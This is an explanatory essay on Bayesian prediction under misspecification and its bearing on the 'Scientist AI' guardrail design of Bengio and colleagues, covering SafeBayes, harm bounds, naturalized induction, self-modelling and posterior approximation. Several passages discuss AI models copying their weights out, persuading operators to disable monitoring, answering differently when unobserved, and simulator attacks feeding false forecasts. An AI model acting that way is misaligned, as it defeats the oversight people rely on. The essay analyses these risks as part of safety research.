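Making the hypothesis class richer can do harm, though the case for an unrestricted language tends to assume otherwise. When the models were correct, allowing 100 covariates instead of 50 made almost no difference, but when they were wrong, the larger class took much longer to recover. However, adding one theory of the right kind, in which the noise depends on the covariates, would have made the class correct and removed the problem. A language that can state anything contains that theory too. The risk is that the class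 lacks a theory of some other regularity in the world but contains thousands of flexible theories that can imitate it.

The paper itself calls the set-up "evilly chosen". It doesn't prove that standard Bayes would fail forever with infinitely many covariates, though it says the experiments strongly suggest this. The effect is smaller when the easy points vary a little instead of being exactly zero. The paper also cites work by De Heide in which its remedy clearly outperformed standard Bayes on several real datasets, so the problem is not confined to invented data, but it is unclear how common it is.

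### Learning more slowly

Their remedy is to raise each theory's likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying by the prior. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the predictor never learns. A value in between makes each observation count as a fraction of an observation.

The right value of η depends on the truth, so the predictor has to choose it from the data. The usual Bayesian criterion, the log loss of the averaged forecast, fails because hypercompression makes that loss look excellent. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method instead scores each candidate η by the expected log loss of forecasting with a single theory drawn at random from the posterior. The method goes through the data in order, computes this expected loss on each next point, and adds up the results. It then picks the η with the lowest total.

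The two criteria differ greatly when the theories disagree. If two equally weighted theories give an outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged forecast of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69. Predicting with one of the theories, drawn at random, has an expected log loss of 1.20. SafeBayes therefore penalizes a posterior spread over conflicting theories but barely penalizes a concentrated one.

In the regression experiments, SafeBayes was slightly worse than standard Bayes when the models were correct and far better when they were wrong. It needed about twice as many points to reach the same error in the wrong-model experiment as in the correct-model one, as one would expect if half the points carry little information. Enlarging the class to 100 covariates hardly affected it. The proof that it converges to the closest theory is more limited, since it requires a bound on how much the theories'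 probabilities can differ and uses an average of all the posteriors so far. Other statisticians have proposed different ways of setting the learning rate, and *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) compares several of them.

A lower learning rate helps less with the coin and the rare harm, because any fixed rate only delays extreme odds. With η = 1/2, a lead of 100 heads still gives odds of 2^50 to 1. In the harm example, η = 0.1 keeps the reported risk at 0.027 after 10,000 observations, but after 100,000 the risk falls to the same 5.5 in a million as before.

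Miller and Dunson's "coarsening" method goes further by using the probability that a theory would produce data close to what was observed, instead of exactly those data. In its simplest approximate form, it uses a learning rate of about c/(c + n) after n observations, so the data never count for more than c observations, however many arrive. If c is 1,000, the mild theory's advantage can never exceed one nat, so the reported harm stays above 0.026. The long-run odds in the coin example also improve, to only about 2 to 1 after a million tosses and a lead of 1,000 heads. The drawback is that the predictor can never confidently separate two theories that differ by 0.001 nats per observation, even if one of them is exactly true.

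Another approach is to choose the weights so that the averaged forecast predicts well. In one version, called stacking, statisticians fit the weights to forecasts of data that were not used to fit the theories. Stacking would give about equal weight to the two coin theories, and also to the fair and biased theories of the device that prints a 1 seven times in ten, so both averages would be right. But stacking with log loss favors the same average that scored well and went wrong in the regression. Its weights also still come from the data, so if no data bear on the disaster, stacking provides no basis for giving the severe theory any particular weight.

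In the regression, the theory closest in KL divergence also predicted the outcome best, so getting back to it solved the problem. That will not be true for every question, and the probability of a rare harm is a likely exception. Grünwald and van Ommen confirm in their supplementary material that neither a lower learning rate nor SafeBayes can handle some failures under misspecification.

### The harm bound without a true theory

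The guardrail from the 2024 paper uses the highest estimate from any credible theory, so it would block the disastrous action for longer than a guardrail that uses the average. With the earlier cut-off of 9.5 × 10^−9, the severe theory stays in the credible set for about 18,500 observations and then drops out. The theorem that keeps a true theory in the set does not apply to the severe theory, because it is false.

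A draft essay, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that the bound has no approximate version to fall back on when realizability fails. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the draft under its rule against text written with language models. The essay therefore carries no authority, but its claim is clear enough to check.

It is correct as a description of the published theorem, since no positive cut-off α is small enough when the truth has no prior weight. Bengio and colleagues' remark about the closest theories does not fill this gap. It concerns where the posterior goes when the data are independent, and it could at most support a bound on the probability of harm according to the closest theory, which is the mild theory in the example above.

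As a claim about what is mathematically possible, it is too strong. The same kind of argument gives a weaker result that the 2024 paper does not state. Take any theory in the class, with prior w, and let P(x) and P*(x) be the probabilities that it and the truth give to all the data so far. The ratio m(x)/P*(x) starts at one and does not increase in expectation, so by Ville's inequality it stays below 1/δ forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The theory's posterior is w P(x)/m(x), and therefore

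posterior ≥ δ × w × P(x)/P*(x) at every step.

For a true theory the last factor is one, so the original floor is unchanged. For a false theory, the floor drops as the theory falls behind the truth, which happens slowly if the theory is a good approximation. Suppose such a theory has a prior of 2^−20 and loses 0.00001 nats per observation, with δ = 0.01. After 100,000 observations it will typically have lost about one nat, and its floor will be about 3.5 × 10^−9 instead of 9.5 × 10^−9. After a million observations, the floor will typically be about 4 × 10^−13. A designer who sets α for a fixed period of use, with a margin for bad luck, can keep the theory in the credible set for that long.

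If that theory also does not underestimate the probability of harm, the guardrail's highest estimate will be at least the true probability. This requires only a theory that is nearly right about the data for a limited time and sufficiently pessimistic about one kind of harm, rather than one that is right about everything. Including pessimistic versions of the good theories in the class makes it easier to meet the requirement of pessimism, but the guardrail would then block more harmless actions.

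The fallback has practical weaknesses. Measuring how far a theory has fallen behind the truth requires knowing P*, so one can only notice when another theory is doing better. Ordinary data also can't confirm that a theory is pessimistic enough about a disaster that has never happened. The draft also argues that checking realizability would amount to checking that the world model is adequate, which is what the guarantee was supposed to establish. That objection applies to the weaker condition too, but less strongly, because engineers can often defend a pessimistic limit on one hazard without a complete theory of the world. Among their open problems, Bengio and colleagues similarly propose deriving bounds from partial explanations, much as people cautiously imagine what could go wrong before making a dangerous decision.

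## Whether a predictor must locate itself in its own model

In the coin and regression examples, we knew what each number measured and how it had reached the predictor. A predictor inside the world gets its data through instruments, cables and people, and any of them can fail. To test a theory of the world against such data, we also need an account of how the world produces the data.

### From physics to data

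Even a theory that gives the exact position of every particle in a laboratory needs a bridge hypothesis to specify which particles make up the camera, which charges on its chip count as a bright pixel, and which cable leads to the predictor. Without one, the theory assigns no probability to the predictor's data, so the data cannot change its weight. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy points out that the bridge can be far more complicated than the physics. The laws may be short and elegant, but translating quantum fields into what a camera records takes a long and messy description.

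A Solomonoff predictor models its data stream directly. Some of its programs may simulate a universe and read the data from one part of it, but the method doesn't require this. A program can predict well without representing the data as charges in a circuit that a leaking pipe could short. Researchers call this kind of reasoner Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. Naturalized induction tries to do without that separation.

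Kosoy gives the example of an AI whose camera someone covers with a towel, turning every pixel black. The AI could keep its ordinary physics or adopt a theory in which a constant of nature changes whenever all the pixels are black. That condition is short for a reasoner that describes the world through its pixels. If it takes 10 extra bits, the strange theory starts with about a thousandth of the ordinary theory's weight. The covered camera shows only black, so its pictures never count against the strange theory. A reasoner that describes the world in terms of particles needs a much longer condition, because it has to single out one camera from all the matter in the universe. If that takes 1,000 bits, the strange theory's relative weight is 2^−1000.

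### The anvil problem

If all of a reasoner's theories are rules for continuing a stream of data, none of them describes the stream ending because something has crushed the computer it runs on. The reasoner can predict a black picture after an anvil lands on the computer, but not that there will be no more pictures and nothing to receive them. An agent with this defect, known as the anvil problem, may let the anvil fall because it expects to go on observing and collecting rewards. Its programmers could train it to avoid anvils, but that would protect it only from the dangers they had thought of.

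Solomonoff's probabilities that the next digit is 0 or 1 can add up to less than one, and we could read the shortfall as the chance that the data will end. But the predictor updates only when the data continue, so each new digit rules out the theories in which the stream had already stopped, and no digit can confirm one. A reasoner that represents itself as a computer has better evidence, because it can learn from what happens to other computers.

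A system that only predicts cannot drop an anvil on itself, so removing its ability to act removes the most direct danger. The false beliefs remain, and they affect its answers to any question about its hardware, faults in its sensors, how its data were selected, or events that depend on its existence. A guardrail has to answer some of these questions. Bengio and colleagues want their guardrail to prevent harms that include copying the system's weights to an outside server and persuading its operators to disable monitoring. To estimate the chance of either, the guardrail needs theories in which the system and its monitors are physical things that people can copy or switch off.

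### A thermometer at its limit

Suppose a thermometer in a chemical reactor shows 500 °C for any temperature of 500 °C or above. The reading rises by 5 degrees a minute until it reaches 500, then stays there for half an hour. The reactor is unsafe above 600 °C.

A predictor with the fixed bridge "the temperature is whatever the display shows" is certain that the reactor is at 500 °C, so it gives the vessel no chance of being above 600. A second predictor treats the thermometer as an object with a limited range. Before the readings, it gave probability 0.9 to the reaction levelling off and 0.1 to it heating up steadily. If the reaction levelled off, it was equally likely to do so at each whole number of degrees from 401 to 500. A constant display of 500 therefore has probability 0.01 under the levelling-off theory, and it has probability 1 under the heating theory. The posterior for heating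 is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 0.92. If the reactor is still heating, it is now at 650 °C, so the second predictor gives a probability of about 0.92 that the vessel is unsafe.

More readings from this thermometer will not settle the disagreement, because both predictors expect to see 500 again. The first predictor forecasts the display perfectly, so its log loss does not show that anything is wrong. Other evidence, such as the thermometer's manual or a pressure gauge, would help, but only a predictor that can consider that the thermometer may be wrong can use it.

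### Statements instead of a sensory stream

The data in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design are statements about the world, such as "Thermometer 12 displayed 500 at noon", which treats the thermometer like any other object. A causal model needs a rule for every statement, and the rule for this one can include the reactor's temperature and the thermometer's range as causes. The bridge hypothesis then becomes an ordinary part of the theory. The predictor also doesn't need to know which thermometer is "its own", because valid statements name their subjects. "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" is a valid statement, while "Hello!" alone is not.

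A further set of variables represents selection. The variable X_i identifies the i-th statement recorded in the dataset. Each record therefore shows both that the statement is true and that it was the one recorded.

A predictor's conclusions can depend heavily on whether it models how its records are produced. Suppose a plant runs 1,000 batches of a chemical, and 100 of them explode and destroy their recording equipment, leaving 900 records of batches that finished normally. If the predictor treats these as a fair sample, their probability under a theory with a 10% explosion rate is 0.9^900, or about 7 × 10^−42, so it will overwhelmingly favor a theory with no explosions. If the first theory also includes the rule that exploded batches leave no record, every record will describe a normal batch whatever the explosion rate, so the 900 records don't count against it. If the predictor then learns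 that the plant started 1,000 batches, the 100 missing records are evidence for that theory. The same reasoning applies to a predictor's own history, since all its records come from times when its equipment was working.

Separating facts from reports of what people have said helps in a similar way. Each report's record includes its source and date, so the predictor can learn how reliable each source is, just as it can learn the faults of a measuring instrument.

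The design is weakest in how it treats real instruments. It counts a "directly measured value" as a fact and assumes that every recorded statement is true. If the software that prepares the data records "The reactor was at 500 °C", the exact posterior gives that statement a probability of one, and neither the manual nor a pressure gauge can lower it. The saturated thermometer then makes the predictor certain of a false temperature before it has made any inference. Bengio and colleagues accept that preparing the data may introduce rare errors, and recommend data-quality checks and more frequent abstention. They state requirements for this software but give no algorithm. It would be safer to record what the instrument displayed and have the predictor infer the temperature, as the design already does with people's claims.

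A predictor that learns from records written by people does not have to locate itself to learn about the world, because those people do the locating when they write the records. This is an advantage over learning from a sensory stream, but the predictor then depends on those people to describe its instruments correctly.

### The predictor's own answers

The 2026 design also has variables for the answers that the system releases. For every possible query, the language includes statements giving the binary digits of the released answer, plus a value that means no prediction was released. This is circular, because people can ask about the released answers, and the answers to those queries need statements of their own. Bengio and colleagues deal with this by building the language in levels, each of which adds statements about the answers to queries from the level below.

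The predictor has to treat a released answer as an intervention (a change made from outside) rather than as evidence. Suppose it gives a 10% probability to a dam having a crack, and it is evaluating a public warning. Someone else who heard the warning might reasonably raise their estimate, because the predictor may have data they lack. If the predictor did the same, it would count its data twice. Treating the warning as an intervention keeps the probability of a crack at 10% and changes only the probabilities of later events, such as residents leaving. The guardrail can then compare the risk of harm if the system releases an answer with the risk if it withholds it. When an answer can affect the event it predicts, software outside the predictor selects what to release.

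The causal models must also exclude any influence of these answers on the predictor's training data. This is reasonable for answers that the system releases after training. If people later record the effects, a future predictor can learn from them as it would from any other events.

### Modelling oneself and knowing one's situation

A predictor with these variables models itself only as one object among others in the world. It can record, for example, that "the predictor returned 0.3 to a hospital at noon". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses "situational awareness" for the further skill of identifying which general knowledge is relevant to oneself and one's present context, and applying it when choosing actions. A situationally aware system would recognise that the current query came from the hospital, and might answer differently because nobody there was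 checking.

Bengio and colleagues' design needs the first kind of knowledge and gives the system no reason to develop the second. Training never rewards an answer for its effects, and the predictor keeps no memory between queries. Situational awareness could still arise, because a guardrail query can include a history of earlier queries, which may contain much of the information the network would need to locate itself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* also cites a finding by Berglund and colleagues that some language models changed their outputs to match AI systems described in their training data, even though the descriptions included no sample outputs. Those models learned by imitating text, which Bengio and colleagues' training is meant to avoid, so the finding may not apply here.

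Researchers have tested models for situational awareness by asking about their architecture and training. Such tests would be a poor guide here, because an accurate predictor should be able to answer those questions as facts about an object, without identifying that object as itself. A better test would be to see whether its answers to the same factual question change when the context suggests that nobody is checking them.

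### Would a blind predictor be wrong?

Some critics object that a predictor will give wrong answers if it ignores its own existence. They are criticizing the 2025 design, which they read as asking for predictions made as though the system's answers had no effect, or as though the system did not exist. They argue that people will consult the predictor to act on its answers, so a forecast for a world without those answers would not describe the world they are acting in. They add that without the predictor, its electricity, chips and researchers would be put to other uses, which would affect the economy and even the weather.

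Suppose a flood threatens a town. The probability of deaths is 0.3 if the residents get no warning and 0.02 if the predictor's forecast reaches them. A predictor that ignores its own influence reports 0.3. This is 15 times too high as a forecast of what will happen after publication, but it is correct as an estimate of what will happen if nobody acts, which the town needs to decide whether to evacuate. The objection therefore succeeds against the 2025 design, as the critics read it, only when users mistake a conditional answer for an unconditional one. But a guardrail that has to judge whether publication is harmful needs both probabilities, and a predictor that ignores its own influence can supply only the 0.3.

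The objection misdescribes the 2026 design, which calls for both. The design also leaves the predictor in the world, because "no prediction" removes only the answer. Ordinary statements can still be about the building, the staff and the electricity bill.

A new predictor may still be inaccurate because it has no record of how people respond to its answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data, but these may be a poor guide to how a frightened town or a financial market will react. Their formal language does not yet include statements about interventions, and they leave the interaction of several predictors to future work.

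The objection is stronger against proposals that remove more of the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers asking a model to predict a world in which nobody sees its predictions. A random number generator would occasionally tell people to ignore the output, and the model would condition every prediction on this having happened. The paper argues that this is probably not enough, because predictions could still have an indirect influence through other AI systems, and that the model should predict a world with no powerful AIs. Removing those AIs makes self-fulfilling predictions less likely, but the answers then describe a world less like the one in which people have to use them.

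### When the true bridge is long

The length of bridge hypotheses creates another risk, which Kosoy discusses in the AXRP interview and credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose the true theory of a predictor's data consists of short physical laws and a very long bridge. A rival theory describes a different universe, where intelligent beings simulate the predictor and write its data somewhere that is easy to specify. If this makes the rival's bridge 100 bits shorter and the theories are otherwise equally long, the rival starts with 2^100 times the true theory's weight.

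The simulators can copy the real data until an important question arises, then supply a false answer. The next observation may refute their theory, but by then someone may have acted on the false answer in a way that can't be undone. Kosoy holds that even a system that only forecasts is vulnerable, because its false forecast can cause the damage.

The argument requires a short theory that contains such beings, who must be willing and able to imitate our data. Kosoy's figure of 100 bits is only an illustration. But if the argument is right, Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem would not help, because it covers only the case where a trained network gives a hidden malicious agent more weight than the exact posterior does. Here the exact posterior would itself give the agent too much weight, and a network that matched it perfectly would count as honest. Bengio and colleagues respond by assuming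 that, under a broad prior, mechanisms capable of such coordinated harm will take up only a small part of the space of models.

### Looking for one's own program

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021, is an attempt to do without separate bridge hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes the universe from outside, without marking any part of it as the observer. The reasoner knows its own source code and looks for places where the universe runs that code. If the universe runs the code on a particular input, the hypothesis predicts that the reasoner will observe that input.

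Each hypothesis covers both physical states and the outputs of programs, so it can connect the number on a screen with the output of the program the computer is running. A calculation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe runs. Roughly, it compares how the physical world would look if a program returned 0 and if it returned 1. If the two have nothing in common, the universe is running the program, and if they are the same, there is no evidence that it is.

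In Kosoy's example, an agent's program takes the sight of a red room as input and returns whether to raise the left or right hand. If the hypothesis implies different physical worlds for the two choices, it predicts that the agent will see a red room. A pure predictor's program would return a probability instead. If the world would differ depending on whether the program returned 0.2 or 0.7 for a given dataset, the universe is running the predictor on that dataset.

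This approach treats destruction by the anvil as an ordinary physical possibility, because a hypothesis can describe a world where a computer runs the code until noon and is then crushed. It also doesn't count copies, so a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors does not make its program's observations twice as likely.

Kosoy argues that ordinary Bayesian hypotheses cannot identify which programs the universe is running, and that the theory needs sets of distributions. For example, a Bayesian might assign equal probability to 0 and 1 as the output of a program that has no connection with the physical world. To show that the universe need not be running the program, we must be able to change every 0 to a 1, leave the physical world as it was, and still have a belief that the hypothesis permits. After the change, the output is certain to be 1, but the hypothesis permits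 only an even chance. The bridge transform therefore treats the program as running, and it does much the same for every other program. If the hypothesis is instead a set of distributions that allows any probability for the output, it permits the change.

The argument applies to this particular way of finding a program in the world. A Bayesian can still use explicit bridge hypotheses, such as a rule that connects a thermometer's display to a reactor's temperature.

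Under the bridge transform, a hypothesis can imply that a program is certainly running but never that it is certainly not running, because a more detailed description of the universe might reveal another place where it runs. For an agent, this leads to what Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle, which forbids the agent to prefer that a program not run. She describes this as the most controversial part of the framework. A pure predictor has no such preferences, but it could still never rule out that a copy of itself was running somewhere, even if it was sure that a particular computer had been destroyed.

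Much of the theory was still unproved when Kosoy described it in 2022. The original article included no bounds on the agent's losses, though she expected simple ones to hold when the agent can learn which universe it is in from an experiment that adds no loss. The article did not explicitly define the simplicity prior the theory needs, and how much computation good decisions would take was an open question. Kosoy also conjectured that physicalist reasoners in the same universe would come to agree, which would block the attack by simulators. She allowed that some Cartesian reasoners might discover physicalism by themselves, in which case building it in would matter less.

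## What is lost when the posterior is only approximated

Many of the guarantees in the Bayesian literature apply to the exact posterior P_n, but users of a Scientist AI would get their answers from the trained network Q. An answer can therefore be wrong because there was too little computing power to make Q match P_n, or because P_n is itself wrong.

### Two gaps

Suppose the true probability that a storage tank leaks this year is 0.10, the exact posterior P_n gives 0.04, and the network outputs 0.01. More computation might correct the approximation error, between 0.04 and 0.01, but not the posterior's own error, between 0.10 and 0.04. The two errors can also offset each other. For example, an output of 0.08 would be a poor approximation of P_n but a better forecast than P_n gives.

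The two gaps remove different guarantees.

| Guarantee | If no theory in the class is true | If Q only approximates P_n |
|---|---|---|
| Total log loss stays within ln(1/w) of the best theory's | Holds | Lost |
| The true theory's weight has a floor | Lost | Lost for the estimated weight |
| All answers fit together as one distribution | Holds | Lost |

An approximation that adds 0.01 nats of loss per observation adds 100 nats over the first 10,000 observations. This already exceeds the first guarantee's bound of 69 nats of extra loss relative to a 100-bit theory, and the total keeps growing.

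Coherence matters because a guardrail's decision should not depend on how someone phrases a question. Suppose Q assigns a 2% probability to a leak in valve A, but only 1% to a leak in valve A or valve B. No probability distribution allows this, since the second event includes the first. A guardrail with a 1.5% limit would block the action if someone asked about a leak in valve A, but allow it if someone asked about a leak in either valve.

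If the two answers are incoherent, at least one of them must differ from P_n, because P_n is coherent. Coherent answers are weaker evidence that the network matches P_n. A network that leaves out one theory completely and averages all the others without error will also give coherent answers.

### Fits that are too narrow

Variational inference replaces the posterior p with the closest member q of a simpler family of distributions, usually the one with the smallest reverse KL divergence. This divergence averages log(q/p) over q rather than over p, which is convenient because q is easy to sample from, while sampling from p is the original problem.

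Suppose the posterior covers two unknown quantities in a chemical process, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The approximating family treats the two as independent Gaussians, each with variance s². Apart from a constant, the reverse KL divergence is

s² / (1 − 0.9²) − ln s²,

which is smallest when s² = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The fit therefore gives each quantity 19% of its true variance. The posterior forms a long, narrow ridge, and reverse KL heavily penalizes any weight that falls beside it, so the fit shrinks until it is about as narrow as the ridge.

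The approximation has a large effect on the estimated probabilities of rare events. If the process becomes dangerous when the first quantity is more than 2 above its mean, the posterior probability of danger is 2.3%, but the fitted approximation gives about two in a million.

Minimizing the forward KL divergence, which averages over p, would give both quantities their correct variance of 1, but the fit would still lack the correlation. If the danger arises when the sum of the two quantities exceeds its mean by more than 4, the probability of danger is 2.0% under the posterior and 0.23% under this second fit.

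A more flexible family can represent the ridge, but reverse KL also penalizes leaving theories out only slightly. If an approximation omits a group of theories with 1% of the posterior and is otherwise exact, its divergence is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Omitting half of the posterior raises the divergence to only 0.69 nats. Adding a minor group of theories therefore reduces the training loss very little, even if no other theories predict a disaster.

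### Samples that miss a theory

Another approach is to draw theories at random from the posterior and average their predictions. If the samples are independent, the average is correct in expectation, but any one set of samples can miss an important theory.

If a theory has 1% of the posterior, the probability that it is absent from 100 independent samples is 0.99^100, or 37%. Suppose this theory gives an action a 0.9 probability of causing harm and the other theories give almost zero. The exact posterior risk is then at least 0.9%. In 37% of runs the estimated risk will be near zero, and in the rest it will be about 0.9%, 1.8% or more, depending on how often the theory was sampled.

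Reducing the chance of a miss to 1% takes 459 samples, which is feasible. The cautious guardrail from the 2024 paper needs to find much less probable theories. For a theory at the earlier floor of one in 105 million, a 99% chance of drawing it at least once would take about 480 million samples. A guardrail of that kind would have to use a targeted search for pessimistic theories instead of relying on random sampling.

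Independent samples are also hard to get. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods move from one theory to a similar one, and only sometimes accept a move to a less probable theory. If every route between two groups of probable theories passes through a theory a million times less probable, the sampler may need around a million attempts to cross. Until it does, all its samples come from one group and may agree closely.

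### An expensive look at a posterior

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used an enormous amount of computing to test how well careful sampling works. Each "theory" was a setting of the weights of an image-recognition network, and the data in the main experiment were 40,960 small photographs of ten kinds of object. Their method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, moves through the possible settings like a particle sliding over a surface.

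Each sample took 70,248 steps, each using all the photographs. The team ran three separate chains on 512 specialized processors and kept 720 samples. The whole run took more computation than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

The three chains largely agreed in their predictions. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities, the pooled chains had hardly more spread than a single chain. But some weights had clearly different distributions in different chains, so the sampling still had not covered the posterior evenly.

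On ordinary test photographs, the averaged predictions were more accurate than those of a single conventionally trained network or an ensemble of 50. The averaging mattered because, for some photographs, the sampled networks alternated between giving the correct label a probability near 1 and a probability near 0. On blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted photographs, averaging did worse than every other method, and when the corruption was severe, even a single conventional network did better. If the samples were close to the exact posterior, much of this failure came from the gap between P_n and P*, and a better approximation would not have fixed that part.

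*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) raised some doubt about how closely the samples approximated the posterior. It reanalysed the same samples and found that the accuracy of the three chains differed by up to 8% on some corruptions, well beyond the variation within each chain. One chain was less robust than the other two on every corruption analysed. The chains' predictions could therefore mostly agree on ordinary photographs but differ on unusual ones. This is worrying for a guardrail, because the proposals on which its accuracy matters most may be unlike its training data.

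These experiments are indirect evidence about the Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues plan to approximate a posterior over causal theories stated in language rather than over network weights. Such theories could be easier or harder to sample than weights.

### Paying for inference in advance

Running a long chain for every question would be far too slow. Amortized inference instead does most of the computation during training. A network learns from many questions and then answers a new one in a single quick calculation, so the training computation is shared across all the answers.

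A network that approximates the posterior may make errors because it uses the same weights to answer different questions. Suppose the network cannot tell two kinds of query apart, and the exact posterior gives a probability of harm of 0.001 for one and 0.1 for the other. The single answer with the lowest log loss is the average of the two, weighted by how often each kind appears in training. If the dangerous kind makes up 1% of the examples, that average is about 0.002, which is 50 times too low for the dangerous queries.

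If the dangerous kind made up half of the examples, the answer would be about 0.05. The 2026 design reweights the examples in this way by requiring the training objective to give a minimum weight to the guardrail's questions. This should help with known kinds of harm, but it also makes the answers to harmless queries about 50 times too high. It changes the direction of the error without teaching the network to distinguish dangerous queries from harmless ones.

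More computation when a question is asked can also improve the answer. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer proposes a few relevant statements, such as the steps of a proof or the possible causes of an event. Q estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages over the results. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth. If it never proposes the mechanism behind a hazard, the averaging will not account for that mechanism.

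### How a GFlowNet builds a theory

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are the amortized method that Bengio's group has developed furthest. A GFlowNet builds a theory one piece at a time, and training adjusts the probability of each choice until the network produces complete theories in proportion to their posterior probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead look for the single highest-scoring theory.

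*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis et al., 2022) applies the method to causal graphs, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. The network starts with a graph that has no arrows. At each step, it either adds an arrow that does not create a cycle or stops. A graph's score is its prior multiplied by its likelihood.

With two variables there are only three graphs. Suppose that "no arrow" scores 1, "A to B" scores 2 and "B to A" scores 5. The posterior probabilities are then 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8, and these should be the network's probabilities for its first choice. Training checks them one pair of graphs at a time. In this small case, the condition for adding an arrow is

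new graph's score × probability of stopping = old graph's score × probability of adding the arrow.

For the arrow from A to B, this gives 2 × 1/8 = 1 × 2/8, so the condition holds. The training loss is the square of the log of the ratio between the two sides. The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require calculating the total score, which is 8 here but in a realistic problem would be a sum over an astronomical number of theories.

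The same feature can cause training to overlook good theories. Suppose training never tries the arrow from B to A, and the network learns to give "no arrow" a probability of 1/3 and "A to B" a probability of 2/3. The check on the arrow from A to B gives 2 × 1/3 = 1 × 2/3, so the loss is exactly zero on everything that training has examined, even though the graph with the arrow from B to A has 62.5% of the posterior.

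In a larger problem, one such omission can remove a whole group of graphs, because a network that almost never adds a certain arrow will almost never visit any graph that contains it. Some groups are hard to find because their arrows are useless separately. Suppose A and B are independent fair coin tosses, and C is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither A nor B alone carries any information about C, so an arrow to C from only one of them makes the graph more complicated without improving its fit. The score rises only when both arrows are present.

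Deleu and colleagues reduce the risk by making some choices at random during training. With only three graphs, this would soon find the missing one. It would help much less with a theory that takes 100 yes-or-no choices to state, because random choices would produce that theory with probability 2^−100. The network can also generalize, using patterns in the theories it has already tried to predict where other good ones are. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network isn't guaranteed to find all the good theories unless it tries every theory.

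### Tests on small causal graphs

Five variables allow 29,281 graphs, few enough to calculate the exact posterior by scoring every one. Deleu and colleagues generated 20 true graphs of this size, drew 100 observations from each, and compared their GFlowNet with the exact answers. The GFlowNet's estimates correlated strongly with the exact probabilities of each arrow, of each indirect causal path, and of each variable being directly relevant to predicting another.

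This is good evidence that the method can work when exact answers are available, but weaker evidence about how it handles rare theories, because a correlation over many features can stay high even if the approximation misses a graph with 1% of the posterior. The comparison also cannot be extended to many more variables, since ten already allow about 4 × 10^18 graphs.

A larger test used 5,400 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, taken under nine experimental conditions, six of which intervened on the proteins. A reference graph drawn up by biologists served as the correct answer. A method's score was the chance that it gave a randomly chosen arrow in that graph a higher probability than a randomly chosen arrow absent from it, so guessing scores 0.5.

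| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior probabilities of arrows | 0.816 |
| GFlowNet | 0.700 |
| MCMC | 0.665 |

The GFlowNet kept about 63% of the exact posterior's advantage over guessing, and MCMC kept about 52%. The exact posterior's score came from an earlier paper, whose method calculates the probability of each arrow without producing a distribution over whole graphs. Deleu and colleagues warn that the reference graph may be unrealistic or incomplete. The scores therefore measure agreement with the biologists' graph and give only a rough idea of how far each approximation was from the posterior.

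The paper also notes that the method may have difficulties as the dataset grows. One likely reason is that differences in fit between theories add up over observations. If one graph fits better than another by 0.01 nats per observation, it is favoured by a factor of 2.7 after 100 observations and by a factor of about 10^23 after 5,400. The peaks of the posterior become much sharper, which makes them harder for a partly random search to find. More data should therefore bring P_n closer to the truth but may make P_n harder to approximate with Q.

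*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) extended the approach to estimate the numbers in each causal rule together with the arrows, and *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis, covers the general theory and its application to causal graphs. A theory in the Scientist AI's language could be far longer than such a graph. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had tried these methods only on theories from particular domains, short enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI models to generate. No one had yet shown whether the methods would scale further.

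### Does more computation close the gap?

Bengio and colleagues' main reply to worries about approximation is that their training objective has a single best solution, P_n. They contrast this with training a network to imitate human answers, where the supply of answers limits accuracy. Their world model can generate as many synthetic examples as computing power allows, so they expect accuracy to keep improving with more computation.

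This is an advantage over an objective whose best solution is not the truth. But it depends on training reaching the minimum, and the three-graph example shows how training can appear to have done so when it hasn't. P_n is the objective's only minimum when the objective counts every query, but training measures it on a sample of queries. Synthetic examples can share this problem, because if the world model has missed a group of theories, its examples will omit them too, and extra training on those examples will bring the network closer to the wrong average.

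A more practical reply is to have the system evaluate every theory that human scientists have proposed. This works immediately in the three-graph example. If the network gives the arrow from B to A a probability of 0.001 and someone makes it check that arrow, the two sides of the condition are 5 × 1/3 and 0.001. The squared log of their ratio is about 55, a large loss, so training will raise the probability.

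The system would then not miss a hazard just because it failed to think of a published theory. It could still give the theory too little weight, as in the example of quantum physics and chemistry. The method also does not help with mechanisms that no scientist has described, which a guardrail for new technologies may encounter.

### Epistemic caution

Definition 4.2 of the 2026 paper covers the most worrying kind of error, which is an answer closer to 0 or 1 than the exact posterior justifies. For a small number ρ, an answer Q fails if it is below ρ/2 while the exact posterior P_n is above ρ, or if it is above 1 − ρ/2 while P_n is below 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.02, for example, an answer of 0.005 fails if the exact posterior is 0.03. Training produces epistemic caution if, for every ρ, the share of users' queries with such failures tends to zero as computation increases.

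Proposition 4.14 states that the Scientist AI will have this property. The proof uses Assumption 4.13, which states that the share of queries on which Q and P_n differ by more than a certain margin tends to zero, and that the margin also tends to zero. Whenever an answer fails, Q and P_n differ by more than ρ/2. Once the margin is below ρ/2, every failure is among the queries that exceed it, so the share of failures also tends to zero.

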